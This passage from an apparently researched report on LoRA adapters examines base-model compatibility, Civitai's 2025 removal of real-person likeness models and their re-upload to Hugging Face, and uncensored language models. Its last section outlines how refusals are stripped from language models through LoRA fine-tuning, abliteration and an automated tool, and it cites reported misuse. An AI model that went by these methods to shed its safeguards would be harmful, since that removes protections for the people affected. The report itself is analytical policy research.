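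*Deepfakes on Demand* reports that Stable Diffusion 1.5, the oldest base, still had over three million monthly downloads on Hugging Face in 2025, compared with 1.1 million for FLUX.1-dev.

### The bases of late 2026

Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026), a copy of the site's changelog, lists many base models that adapter makers can choose from. In November 2026, people could still train adapters on Civitai for Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, Pony, Illustrious, NoobAI and FLUX.1, and also for newer models such as Chroma and Anima. In one week of October, Civitai added Krea 3, Flux.3 Klein and MOSS Image to its generator, and a week later anyone could train adapters for MOSS Image.

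Anima is a return to small models, with a sixth as many weights as FLUX.1. According to BizyAir's *Anima-Base-v1.0* (2026), CircleStone Labs and Comfy Org built it with two billion weights and trained it on several million anime images with a cut-off date of September 2025. It can therefore draw characters who first appeared after Illustrious was finished, and it should need less memory than Flux. Its creators say it works poorly for realistic pictures.

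Adapters are also spreading to video models, such as Alibaba's Wan. In August 2026, a user's list on Hugging Face showed 1.68 million downloads for a repackaged version of Wan and 817,000 for Anima. These counts measure interest in the base models, not how many people used adapters with them.

Licences still matter because Civitai must comply with them when it runs models for its users. Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) announced that Stability AI would forbid sexually explicit use of its models from 31 July 2025, and that Civitai was withdrawing the company's core models from its generator. The generator offered SDXL in October 2026, so the withdrawal was either partial or temporary. That month, Civitai began putting an "SFW only" badge on base models whose licences don't allow mature content. Creators who want to earn Buzz from explicit adapters have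 a reason to avoid those bases.

### Adapters that do not load

A new model usually has matrices of different sizes from those of earlier models. Stable Diffusion 1.5 represents each piece of a prompt as 768 numbers, version 2.0 uses 1,024, and SDXL uses 2,048. In a layer that reads the prompt, a rank-16 adapter for 1.5 has an A matrix with 16 rows and 768 columns. That matrix can't multiply SDXL's 2,048 numbers, so software has to reject or skip that part of the file. The number of layers differs too.

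In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute looked for a way to identify, without generating any images, adapters that produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM). They tested their method on harmless adapters. They had to train separate detectors for Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and FLUX.1-schnell because the models' layers differ in number and size.

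Makers often train a new version of an adapter for each base model. The model-hosting company fal trained one striped-pattern style on eight models, including Wan 2.2, for a comparison in its *Krea 2 Style LoRAs*. Each version needed only five training images and 100 steps. Converters are an imperfect alternative to retraining.

*loras krea 2* (2026), a collection of files copied from Civitai, lists a fantasy style that its maker offers for Flux, Pony, Illustrious, Z-Image Turbo, Anima and Krea 2. Pony and Illustrious have separate entries although both share SDXL's matrix shapes, so matching shapes evidently aren't enough for one adapter to work well on both.

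### Adapters that load but work badly

Pony is the best-known example. SDXL adapters fit Pony's weight matrices, but Winnougan, in *PDXL?*, asked a developer for Pony versions of their LoRAs because the SDXL ones weren't working on it. According to a Nordy tutorial, Civitai lists Pony separately because it works only with LoRAs made for it. These are users' accounts rather than measurements, and "only" may be too strong, since an SDXL adapter could keep part of its effect on Pony and still be too weak or distorted to be useful.

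There are two likely causes. Heavy retraining can shift the adapter's inputs much further than ordinary fine-tuning does. Retraining can also change how the model represents prompts. Suppose the original text encoder turns a prompt p into the numbers E(p). In the first layer that reads the prompt, the adapter adds

sBA × E(p)

If the retrained model has a different encoder, E′, the same prompt and the same adapter give

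sBA × E′(p)

The adapter's A matrix may respond strongly to E(p) and hardly at all to E′(p).

Illustrious's developers retrained the text encoders along with the rest of the model, which can considerably change what a word means in a prompt. On Danbooru, the tag "doctor" can refer to a profession or to a particular character, and Illustrious 0.1 confused the two. A hospital-scene adapter trained on SDXL could give quite different results from the same prompt on Illustrious.

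Pony also needs unusual prompts. Stable Diffusion Art's *Pony Diffusion XL v6 prompt tags* explains that Pony's creator ranked the training images by quality and tagged them with scores. A mistake in training made the tags longer than intended, so users begin their prompts with a string such as "score_9, score_8_up, score_7_up". Someone who tries an SDXL adapter on Pony without these tags may get a poor picture and wrongly blame the adapter.

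One attempted fix suggests that the text encoder is an important part of the compatibility problem. PromptHero's *EveryLoRA* reproduces a Civitai creator's instructions for merging Pony with other SDXL models. The first step is to give the other model a special text encoder, which is supposed to keep the merged model compatible with LoRAs. The creator reports that a test merge worked fine but gave slightly boring results. A stronger test would compare pictures made with the same adapters, with and without the new encoder.

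Compatibility is a matter of degree. According to the user guide *PonyXL Notes*, Pony LoRAs still work on popular merges of Pony, though sometimes with less effect. Park and colleagues show a character adapter for Illustrious 0.1 that also works on version 2.0. Their evidence is one character, but they also found that Illustrious text encoders were interchangeable without major problems, which would help explain the result.

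Matching shapes can also hide mistakes. Until October 2026, a bug in Civitai's training tool made it use plain SDXL as the base when people continued training an adapter for Illustrious or Pony. Because every matrix fits, such a run can finish normally and still produce an adapter for the wrong model.

### How widely people use an adapter in practice

*Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) measured how many models people used each adapter with. It analysed 68,195 processing records, containing 874 different adapters, from a commercial image service run by Alibaba. The records cover 24 days in November and December 2024.

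| Number of models an adapter appeared with | Adapters | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One or two | 786 | 89.8% |
| 3 to 17 | 83 | 9.5% |
| 18 or more | 5 | 0.6% |

About 79% of the adapters appeared with only one model. Zhang and colleagues call these models base models, but most were probably fine-tuned derivatives, since a separate file from the same service lists 86 of them and only a handful of original image bases were in use in 2024. Each of the five most widespread adapters must have been used mainly on models derived from the same original base, because a single adapter file can't fit several architectures.

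These figures show that adapters can spread across many checkpoints but that few do. The figures may understate how many could, because most adapters had very little use. The median adapter appeared only five times in the records, so it could have appeared with at most five models. The five widespread adapters averaged 187 uses each and together made up about 6% of all adapter use. A fairer comparison would include only adapters with similar numbers of uses.

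Adapters were also used less often than one might expect from how many are on hubs. They appeared in 22.3% of the records and in 16.8% of the 26,823 requests in the service's separate list. Zhang and colleagues could not link the two files to explain the difference. Only 1.6% of the records combined several adapters. This weakens the idea that image users publish adapters as separate files because they like to combine them, although people who run models at home may combine them more often.

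The study covers one service for less than a month. The company replaced the names of models and adapters with anonymous codes, so nobody can tell what the five widespread adapters did. They could be general tools that would suit almost any checkpoint, such as one that adds detail.

### Whether adapters keep users on a base

A base with many adapters should attract users, some of whom will make more adapters for it. Creators also earn Buzz from Civitai's generator, which gives them another reason to choose a popular base. This feedback could keep an old base in use after better ones appear.

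The adapters already available for a base model can attract new users, who then make more. For example, *Adapters as Data* (2026), a study of how adapters relate to one another, needed many adapters for the same base. It used a published collection of 64,974, all trained on Realistic Vision, a version of the four-year-old Stable Diffusion 1.5. The collection contained only rank-1 adapters, so the researchers trained some rank-2 adapters on the same base.

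Whether artists behave the same way is harder to establish. *LoRAShield* and *What Lurks Within?* both report that Stable Diffusion 1.5 was Civitai's most popular base in 2025, which fits the feedback account. But a total includes every adapter people have uploaded since 2022, so an old base can stay in first place long after most makers have stopped using it. Monthly counts of new adapters for each base would be more informative.

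Africa and colleagues found a very different distribution when they collected 63,288 image adapters from a large platform that they don't name.

| Base family | Share of adapters |
|---|---|
| Flux | 68.7% |
| SDXL, including Pony and Illustrious | 18.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 4.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 and 3 | 2.0% |
| Wan | 1.7% |
| Qwen-Image | 1.5% |
| Z-Image | 1.4% |
| Other | 2.1% |

The contrast with Civitai could reflect the later date or a different community. Either way, the most popular base on one site can be a minor one on another. The low share for Stable Diffusion 2 and 3 is consistent with their poor reception. The family totals overstate how many adapters a user of any one model can choose from, because the Flux row combines several models and the SDXL row includes Pony.

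Something besides feedback must also influence which base models adapter makers choose. If makers chose purely in proportion to the number of adapters each base already had, a new base would never get any, but SDXL, Flux and Anima all started with none and later gained them.

A new base may also need fewer adapters than the totals suggest. In the Alibaba records, the 44 most popular adapters accounted for 53.5% of adapter use. If demand on a new base were similar, remaking a few dozen adapters would meet about half of it. Retraining can be cheap for makers who still have their training images, as fal's five-image experiment shows. Rarely used adapters are harder to replace because each has few users and its maker may have lost interest.

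Some creators make adapters for both old and new base models. On the LoRA-sharing site Arc en Ciel, justTNP offers an adapter for one character on NoobAI and for another on Anima. On another page of the site, ten of the first eleven adapters are for Anima, but justTNP made nine of those ten. A few productive creators can therefore supply a new base with adapters quickly, and a short list of recent uploads can make a base look more widely adopted than it is.

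People seem to have had different reasons for leaving a base that already had many adapters. SDXL offered higher resolution and followed prompts more accurately. Pony and Illustrious added characters, styles and explicit content that plain SDXL lacked. Flux attracted adapter makers despite its size and licence, probably because of its image quality. Hardware limits, by contrast, helped the smallest models, including Stable Diffusion 1.5 and later Anima. None of the studies discussed here asked users why they moved, so these explanations rest mainly on what each base offered and when people adopted it.

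NoobAI could be a better test of the feedback. It descends from Illustrious, so some Illustrious adapters should work on it, while Flux launched without any compatible adapters. If existing adapters matter a lot, new bases that can use them should grow faster than equally good ones that can't. A researcher would need monthly upload and usage figures for each base, and a measure of image quality that doesn't depend on the adapters.

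## Real-person likeness models: Civitai's 2025 removal and the re-uploads

Until May 2025, Civitai let users share likeness adapters, which reproduce the appearance of an identifiable real person. It then removed tens of thousands of likeness models, most of them probably adapters, and users copied some of the files to Hugging Face. The removal is a large-scale test of whether a hub can stop a trait from spreading by deleting the adapters that carry it.

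### Likeness adapters before the ban

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins and colleagues counted 34,439 Civitai models tagged "celebrity", 80% of which were labelled as LoRAs. These models had been downloaded almost 15 million times by the end of 2024, or roughly 570,000 times a month. Another 197 likeness models on Hugging Face bring the total to almost 35,000.

Demand extended well beyond a few stars. The 100 most downloaded models accounted for only about 10% of downloads. Of those 100 models, 97 depicted a woman, one a man and two mixed groups. Most of the people were actors or musicians, but 14 models were of pornographic performers and 13 of internet personalities. In the full set, more than 1,000 models had an Instagram tag, and one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there.

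A fairly small group of people supplied most of the models. About half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one model each, so the other half had shared about 96% of the total. One account had uploaded 975 models.

Hawkins and colleagues' finding that 96% of likeness models depict women comes from a smaller sample. They searched both sites for image models with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in their names, dropped those with few downloads, and on Civitai kept only LoRAs. They then read the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349 models and judged that about 2,080 were meant to depict real people.

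| Base family and site | Models examined | Models of real people | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, Hugging Face | 3,872 | 11 | 0.3% |
| Stable Diffusion, Civitai | 7,119 | 799 | 11% |
| Flux, Hugging Face | 1,286 | 186 | 14.5% |
| Flux, Civitai | 3,072 | 1,085 | 35% |

On both sites, likeness models made up a much larger share of Flux models than of Stable Diffusion models. By December 2024, their share of Flux LoRAs on Civitai had reached 44%. These shares may not hold for either site as a whole, because the search missed models whose names don't mention a base model.

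According to Hawkins and colleagues, someone can make a likeness adapter from as few as 20 pictures in about 15 minutes on a computer with 24 GB of graphics memory. They took these figures from uploaders' descriptions and online tutorials rather than training an adapter themselves. Some of the most popular models used around 200 pictures. But hobbyists evidently found this manageable, since Civitai received almost 2,400 new likeness models in December 2024 alone.

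It is harder to tell how many people used the models for sexual images. Civitai prohibited mature or suggestive pictures of real people, so uploaders had a reason to hide this use. They tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy" but only 0.2% "nude". In the smaller sample, 257 models depicted a real person and had a model name that suggested sexual content, usually because the person worked in pornography. For ethical reasons, the team generated no images, so it couldn't test what the models produced.

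For the 404 Media article *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, Maiberg (2025) spent time in online groups that make non-consensual pornography and saw how easily members combined a downloaded likeness adapter with a separate adapter for a sexual act. They did this on their own computers or on cloud services, where Civitai couldn't enforce its rule against the resulting pictures.

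The count of almost 35,000 is probably too low, because it leaves out private files and any Civitai models without the tag. It may also include some models of people who agreed to be depicted, although Hawkins and colleagues found no mention of consent on the model pages they examined. Wagner and Cetinic found a similar number using Civitai's marker for real people, so the estimated scale does not depend on one tag.

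### Models as content and as tools

Civitai treated the picture as the problem in its rule and the adapter as a neutral tool. Robert Gorwa and Michael Veale explain in *Moderating Model Marketplaces* why this distinction is hard to maintain.

A model can contain content that it memorised from its training data. GPT-J, an open language model, has memorised at least 1% of its training data. A model can also reconstruct something without having stored an exact copy, as when an audio model generates new sentences in a real person's voice. A likeness adapter does the same with a person's appearance, producing new pictures in which the person is recognisable.

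Gorwa and Veale compare memorised content to a compressed file. They argue that if anyone can easily extract the original, the law should treat the compressed version like the original. The legal position of reconstructed content is less clear. A model might count as legally equivalent to an illegal image when its page includes a prompt that produces the image, or as soon as it can produce one. Likeness adapters make this question urgent because an adapter published with ordinary portraits can produce pornography when a user adds it to a sexual checkpoint.

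They also list what a moderator could consider when deciding whether to remove a model: its maker's intentions, how people have used it, or how they are likely to use it given its capabilities. Makers of likeness adapters can disguise their intentions with mild sample pictures and a note discouraging explicit use. Misuse happens mostly on other people's computers, so a hub has to rely on outside reports. A rule based on capability avoids both problems, but it also removes adapters with legitimate uses. Two of the models Civitai deleted depicted Vladimir Putin, as 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* points out, and people might have wanted those for satire.

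Hugging Face faced the same choice in 2022, when the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher uploaded GPT-4chan. He had trained this language model on over 130 million posts from 4chan's politics board, then used it to post more than 30,000 messages there. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, first proposed keeping the model online with more warnings and without the one-click demonstration. The company eventually blocked all access, though one user objected that "a model is a tool".

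Hugging Face had no detailed content policy at the time. By 2023 it had one that applied to models as well as comments. The policy restricted sexual content made without the consent of the people shown, and any content published without "the explicit consent of the people represented". Hawkins and colleagues conclude that every likeness model on the site probably broke the second rule. They also think enforcement depended on complaints, since almost 200 such models were still there in December 2024.

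Civitai enforced a stricter rule for children. It prohibited photorealistic depictions of minors and reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material. Hawkins and colleagues found no such models, which they take as evidence that a hub can enforce a ban if it checks uploads in advance. This evidence is limited because the 400 is the company's own figure and the team searched only public names and descriptions.

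### The removal, step by step

Civitai changed its rules in stages during the spring of 2025. It first banned depictions of incest, self-harm and several fetishes, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. In the same announcement, it stopped creators from earning money with content about real people and made that content harder to find, but it allowed likeness adapters to stay on the site.

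These concessions did not satisfy Civitai's card payment processor. On 19 May, Civitai announced that it would stop taking cards on 23 May, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. From then on, users could no longer buy Buzz or start new memberships.

Maiberg reports that Civitai announced the ban on the same Friday, saying it would remove all models and images of real people, sexual or not. Uploaders would keep access to their own files for a short time. Users who tried to save other people's adapters found that many were already gone, and Maiberg's searches confirmed this.

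404 Media later reported that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 likeness models. It based this on data from Wagner and Cetinic, who had continued to collect the site's records. That is more than Hawkins and colleagues' 34,439, but growth could explain much of the difference. At December's rate of 2,400 a month, five more months would bring the total to about 46,000. Models without the celebrity tag could account for the rest.

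### Payment companies, laws and Civitai's own decision

Payment companies determined when the ban came and probably how broad it was. Civitai called the ban "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said it had to be finished within the week. Its old processor had already withdrawn, so the ban was meant to help it find a replacement. Journalists had criticised the site's likeness adapters since 2023, but Civitai kept them until its income was at risk, then removed them within weeks.

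404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that Tensor.Art, a competing site for image models, also cited pressure from payment processors as its reason for "temporarily" limiting pornographic models and models of celebrities. Two competitors giving the same reason for restricting the same kinds of model is better evidence of that pressure than Civitai's explanation alone.

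New laws seem to have played a smaller part. Civitai cited the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had just signed, and the European Union's AI Act. Maiberg describes the US act as a law about non-consensual sexual content, so it gave Civitai no obvious duty to delete an adapter with fully clothed sample pictures. The act may still have influenced Civitai through payment companies, which could see more legal risk in a customer that hosts tools for making illegal images. Civitai may also have preferred to blame the law because users might resent a legal requirement less than a commercial decision.

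Civitai could have kept the adapters and done without card payments, as it reportedly now does for its mature content. Instead, it removed likeness adapters, although it said it had "spoken at length" about their value. It has not named the processor or published the processor's demands, so it is unclear whether the payment companies insisted on a ban on all real people or would have accepted a narrower one.

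### What happened to the files

Some users began archiving Civitai's models as soon as the company mentioned pressure from its processor. Their Discord group had over 100 members by late May and several hundred by July. One member told the group that "many thousands" of models could no longer be saved.

In July 2025, 404 Media found more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face. It started from Wagner and Cetinic's list, which gave each model's name, former address and hash. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, so identical files have the same hash even if their names differ. The hashes helped because the re-uploaders had given the copies names such as "Test model", and searching Hugging Face for a celebrity didn't find them. A separate website matched the old names and sample pictures to the new files.

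Civitai had offered storage, search and previews in one place. Under this arrangement, Hugging Face stored the adapters, while outsiders supplied the search function and the previews. This limited what Hugging Face could notice from a page alone, although the company could have compared its files with a list of the deleted hashes. That would catch only exact copies, since changing a single value produces a different hash. To find slightly altered copies, a hub would have to compare the weights themselves.

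The 5,000 copies are about a tenth of the 50,000 deletions. The count is a minimum, because 404 Media could find only the copies the archivists had indexed, and the group was still uploading more. It is also far more than the 197 likeness models Hawkins and colleagues found on Hugging Face in 2024, although they searched differently and left out files with few downloads.

Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions. The outlet reported that nothing in Hugging Face's policy explicitly forbade models of real people, which conflicts with Hawkins and colleagues' reading. Either Hugging Face had removed the clause about consent by then, or 404 Media didn't think it covered models. Either way, users could have been unsure whether the re-uploads broke a rule.

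Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported in June 2026 that Hugging Face had deleted some of the hundreds of adapters journalists had identified a year earlier. Most of the uploaders still had their accounts. Many other adapters remained, and a single user was hosting more than a dozen LoRAs for making nude images of people in and around politics, including sitting members of Congress. Their sexual purpose was clearer than that of an ordinary likeness adapter, because their file names showed that they were for a base model used mainly for pornography.

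*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of an anonymous image board, suggests that deleted models often stay in circulation. It collected 4,216 working links to models that the board's users had shared. Among the models shared through one platform, 99.6% had first appeared on Hugging Face or Civitai, and 63% had been taken down there at least once but were still available elsewhere. The study recommends that hubs focus on blocking harmful uploads, because deletion comes too late.

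The 63% figure shows that people on this board still rely heavily on copies of deleted models, but it doesn't measure how often deletion fails. The researchers collected only links that still worked, so a model that had disappeared completely could not enter the sample. For example, a hub might delete 1,000 models, of which 63 survive as copies, while 37 models that no hub ever deleted also circulate. Deleted models would then make up 63% of those in circulation, even though deletion had eliminated almost 94% of its targets.

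### Remnants on Civitai and the division of the site

The ban left some deepfake material on Civitai itself. Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn; authorities stepping in*, citing MIT Technology Review, reported in February 2026 that old bounties requesting deepfakes, and the responses to them, were still on the site. Most of the deepfake bounties had asked for LoRAs. The article doesn't say whether visitors could still download the winning files. Without the files, the old entries would do less harm, but they would still show whom people had targeted.

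*Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) also concludes that some prohibited models survived the removals. Its search of Civitai and Hugging Face for terms associated with abusive sexual material found over 29,000 models. That count is a poor estimate of how many models broke the rules, because the terms included ordinary words such as "realistic", and the paper cautions that a single term doesn't establish a model's purpose.

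TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai* reports that Civitai divided its site in April 2026, mainly because of pressure from payment processors. It says civitai.com became a site without adult content and all mature content moved to civitai.red. Sogni's *The creator-first Civitai alternative*, a competitor's advertisement, also gives April as the date but says the full catalogue moved to civitai.red. It adds that the new site accepts only cryptocurrency.

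Civitai's changelog, as copied by Releasebot, refers to civitai.red as one of the company's own addresses, so the second site exists. The April date and the payment terms come from less reliable sources. None of these accounts mentions an end to the ban on real people. If the reported payment terms are right, deleting the likeness adapters did not solve Civitai's problem with card companies, which also objected to sexual content that didn't depict real people.

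### What the law covers

Laws on sexual deepfakes mostly cover the images, so an adapter that can produce an unlimited number of them may stay online.

| Measure | Images | Adapter files |
|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | Platforms must remove sexual deepfakes within 48 hours | No explicit ban on distribution |
| UK offences | Creating and sharing them is illegal | No explicit ban on distribution |
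| UK law on tools | – | Covers tools for making such images; passed, but not in force in June 2026 |
| EU ban from 2 December 2026 | Covers AI-generated intimate imagery | Unclear for an adapter on its own |

The 48-hour limit in the table comes from *Deepfake Nudes* (2026), an article by CaraComp, a company that sells face-recognition software. The article also reports that 48 US states have their own laws. Transformer found no explicit US ban on distributing tools that make deepfake nudes. Reporting an explicit picture on an adapter's page could therefore get the picture removed but leave the adapter available. In January 2026, the US Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, another bill about forged sexual images.

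British law on child abuse images already goes further. Gorwa and Veale note that it covers data "capable of conversion" into an indecent image of a child, and they think a generative model could meet that definition in some circumstances. The offence for intimate images of adults has no such wording and applies where a picture appears to show the victim in an intimate scene. The new law on tools is supposed to fill this gap. It would clearly apply to an adapter advertised as a way to undress someone. Whether it applies to a likeness adapter with innocent sample pictures may depend on how courts judge the adapter's purpose.

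The EU's ban is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to its AI rules. The bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material apply from 2 December 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The EU aims to ban "nudification" applications, which undress people in photographs, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. An adapter is harder to classify than an application because it can't produce images until someone loads it on a base model. A likeness adapter may also not be sexual until a user combines it with something else.

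Hubs' own position in EU law is uncertain. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to have a procedure for handling complaints about illegal content, but its strictest duties apply only to those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Gorwa and Veale doubt that Hugging Face was that large in 2023. They also found that the AI Act barely addressed hubs. Regulators could order a hub to take down a model, but it was unclear when uploading an openly licensed model would bring it under the Act's main duties. Their analysis predates the Omnibus, so it doesn't cover how the new ban applies to hubs.

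### Whether the removal worked

People who consider the removal a failure can point to the more than 5,000 models that reappeared within two months. A user needs only one working copy to make any number of pictures, and people who had downloaded an adapter before May 2025 still had it. Maiberg expected the ban to slow the makers of non-consensual pornography only briefly, because they could upload their work to other sites.

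The opposing argument is that Civitai offered more than storage. People could search for a name, look at sample pictures and download the file in one place, and for a time the site paid creators. The copies on Hugging Face had none of this on their own pages. Casual users, who might never have heard of the archive, would be less likely to find an adapter. Creators also lost a large audience. Members of a Telegram group for non-consensual pornography complained about the removal, and one prolific maker said it had affected them. These accounts are anecdotal, but they suggest that the ban caused some difficulty.

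Both views are compatible with 5,000 surviving copies, because total downloads also depend on how often each copy is downloaded. Suppose the copied adapters had accounted for half of the 570,000 monthly downloads before the ban. About 28,500 downloads a month would remain if each copy now attracted a tenth as many as its original, and about 228,000 if each attracted 80% as many.

Archived adapters should also become less useful as users move to newer base models. A determined maker can quickly train a replacement, but everyone else who wants one must also train it or find someone willing to share it, whereas before the ban one upload to Civitai was enough for everyone.

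Hugging Face could provide the most useful data by matching the copies to the deleted originals by hash and comparing their monthly downloads with Civitai's earlier figures for the same files. Its public counts may not be good enough, because the site doesn't track downloads for some adapters with missing metadata. Researchers would also need to know how many new likeness adapters appear each month across all the hubs. If that number has fallen far below the 2,400 that Civitai alone received in December 2024, the ban probably discouraged makers as well as downloaders.

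The effect on the people depicted matters more than either count. Researchers could pair people whose adapters had similar numbers of downloads before the ban, but only one of whom had an adapter that survived as a copy. If new sexual deepfakes became rarer for those without a surviving copy, deletion would have protected them. Archivists may have saved the adapters of the people in greatest demand, which could bias the comparison.

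A fall in the use of likeness adapters could also mean that people had switched to image-editing models, which can work from a single photograph without an adapter for the person. Engadget describes tests by AI Forensics, a European non-profit, of nine popular editing tools on Hugging Face in June 2026. Seven of them undressed an AI-generated woman on request. The group then put up its own tool, which only recorded what people asked for. It received 1,081 requests within a week, 73% of them sexual, although its page did not advertise adult use.

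Editing tools probably matter most for private individuals, who are less likely than celebrities to have an adapter on a public hub. A study of the ban that counted only adapters would miss anyone who had switched to these tools, so it could find that the ban worked even if the number of victims stayed the same or grew.

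## Adapters that remove content limits, and the side effects they carry

Likeness adapters and many "unlocked" image adapters give an image model new abilities, but unlocking a language model usually means weakening its existing tendency to refuse certain requests. Training an adapter can also change behaviour that its maker didn't intend to change.

### What unlocking means

Some of an image model's limits come from its training data. Stable Diffusion 2.0's training data, for example, lacked sexual images. An adapter has to be trained on new pictures to add such material, as Civitai's explicit adapters are. Other limits come from a separate filter that checks the prompt or the finished picture. An adapter can't remove this filter because it isn't part of the model's weights. Whoever runs the software decides whether to use the filter.

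Developers usually train language models to refuse some requests, but the knowledge needed to answer them mostly stays in the weights. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a single direction in a model's internal activity controlled its refusals. This would explain why a small change can affect refusals on many subjects at once. An image adapter, by contrast, typically adds one subject or style.

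But weakening a model's refusals doesn't give it new knowledge. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report, mentions early research in which developers filtered material on biological weapons out of the training data. The resulting models gave less harmful information.

People remove refusals by fine-tuning a model, often with a LoRA, or by editing its weights directly, a method called "abliteration". *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) cites a team that used LoRA to remove most safeguards from a language model with 70 billion weights for under $200. Abliteration requires no adapter training and produces a changed checkpoint. According to research that WYSU cites, abliterated models on Hugging Face now outnumber those whose refusals were removed by other methods.

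### How many uncensored models people have published

Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for language models with terms such as "uncensored" in their names, tags or descriptions. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) used a similar search, then crawled the most active accounts and used GPT-5 to classify the results.

| | Sokhansanj | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Up to 9 September 2025 | January 2024 to early March 2026 |
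| Model repositories | 8,608 | 12,182 |
| Most common base families | Llama (about half), then Qwen | Llama and Qwen (roughly 30% each) |
| Files for home computers | 53.5% include GGUF files | 67% are compressed copies |
| Merges | – | 4.5% |
| Separate adapters | – | – |

The 10a Labs total consists of 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies and 547 merges. Both totals are approximate. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", which doesn't necessarily mean that a model has weaker refusals, and 10a Labs did not check GPT-5's classifications by hand. Searches by name can also miss models. 10a Labs reports that *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,000 by starting from a small set of known examples and analysing relationships between models.

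WYSU reports that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. In Sokhansanj's data, the share of uncensored models built on Qwen rose from 16.6% before March 2025 to 32.1% afterwards. 10a Labs attributes the rise of Chinese base models mainly to availability, since Qwen is widely used for every kind of derivative.

Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads of uncensored models, though 837 of the models had no download data. For comparison, one ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million. Uncensored models made up only about 0.4% of the more than two million models on the site.

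Sokhansanj probably undercounts downloads of quantised (compressed) models. He reports that they received only 10.1% of downloads, which he takes as a sign that users prefer full-precision files. But a single account, mradermacher, received 21.5% of downloads, and 10a Labs identifies it as the largest publisher of compressed copies. Both figures can be right only if most of that account's downloads were of uncompressed files. Sokhansanj inferred quantisation from incomplete metadata, so he probably counted many compressed files as full-precision. The journal printed a two-page notice about the article in January 2026, listed as Sokhansanj (2026), and readers who need exact figures may want to check them against it.

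Neither study reports how many of these models are separate adapters or have an adapter merged into them. The large number of compressed copies suggests that most people run uncensored language models as complete files, as they do with other language models.

### Copying the trait and recreating it

People had repackaged each original an average of 2.4 times, according to 10a Labs. But other accounts made about 1,800 copies of 192 originals from one producer, huihui-ai, an average of more than nine each. Without that producer, the overall average falls to about 1.9.

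10a Labs concludes that deleting an original does little to reduce supply. This is convincing for models with many copies, but an average number of copies can't show how many originals have none. A hub might achieve more by acting against the accounts that do most of the copying, since three of them made 52% of the compressed copies. One of the three, Triangle104, disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models after 10a Labs collected the data. 10a Labs says the account's 936 compressed models remain available as further copies, but it doesn't count how many do.

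Makers can also recreate the trait on each new base model. In late 2025, the developer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released a program that automates abliteration. Makers published about 89 uncensored originals a month in the 22 months before its release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The program accounted for 54% of originals in early 2026. If that share held for the whole period after release, makers published about 155 a month using other methods, still well above the earlier average, so the program explains only part of the increase.

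One account used the program on models from 72 base families in 79 days. Unrelated models gained the same trait without passing it to one another, so the outcome only resembles horizontal spread. The trait came from a shared program, whereas image models get theirs from a shared adapter. The program also avoids the compatibility problems of adapters because it makes a new change for each model.

Ease of use seems to affect which uncensored models people build on. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended an uncensored model. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 in late 2025, and the increase began before Weidmann's program appeared. It coincided with the growth of Ollama, software with its own model library that downloads and runs a model with one command. About 43% of the applications mentioned Ollama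 in their descriptions. Dolphin, a model family available by default in Ollama, powered 30% of them.

Companies take part as well. Venice.ai commissioned an uncensored version of a Mistral model from Dolphin's creator, and hobbyists then published 73 repackaged copies of it.

### Why people use them, and the documented harms

Weidmann told NPR that AI models are tools, and objected that a "very small set of entities" decides what they may answer. Others in NPR's report said that security researchers use models without refusals to study attacks, and that police can use them to simulate terrorist plots. Users also complain that ordinary chatbots refuse harmless requests.

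The applications on GitHub give some idea of actual uses. General chatbots made up 37% of them, while cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16% each. Another 92 were for sexual role-play or stories. Over-refusal may explain the document-processing programs, because one refusal can interrupt an automatic process, but 10a Labs didn't ask developers for their reasons. On medicine, WYSU quotes only a general warning from the *International AI Safety Report* that features useful in medicine or research can also be used for harm.

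10a Labs classed 411 of the applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, including tools for fraud and writing malware, and the rest as ambiguous. These labels describe each application's apparent purpose, not whether anyone used it to cause harm.

The reported harms are mostly anecdotes. A person in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack on a building. Someone on a cybercrime forum recommended Weidmann's program to a person who wanted to make scam calls. People run these models on their own computers, so the developers can't see what users ask. The anecdotes don't show whether the models gave criminals anything they couldn't have found elsewhere.

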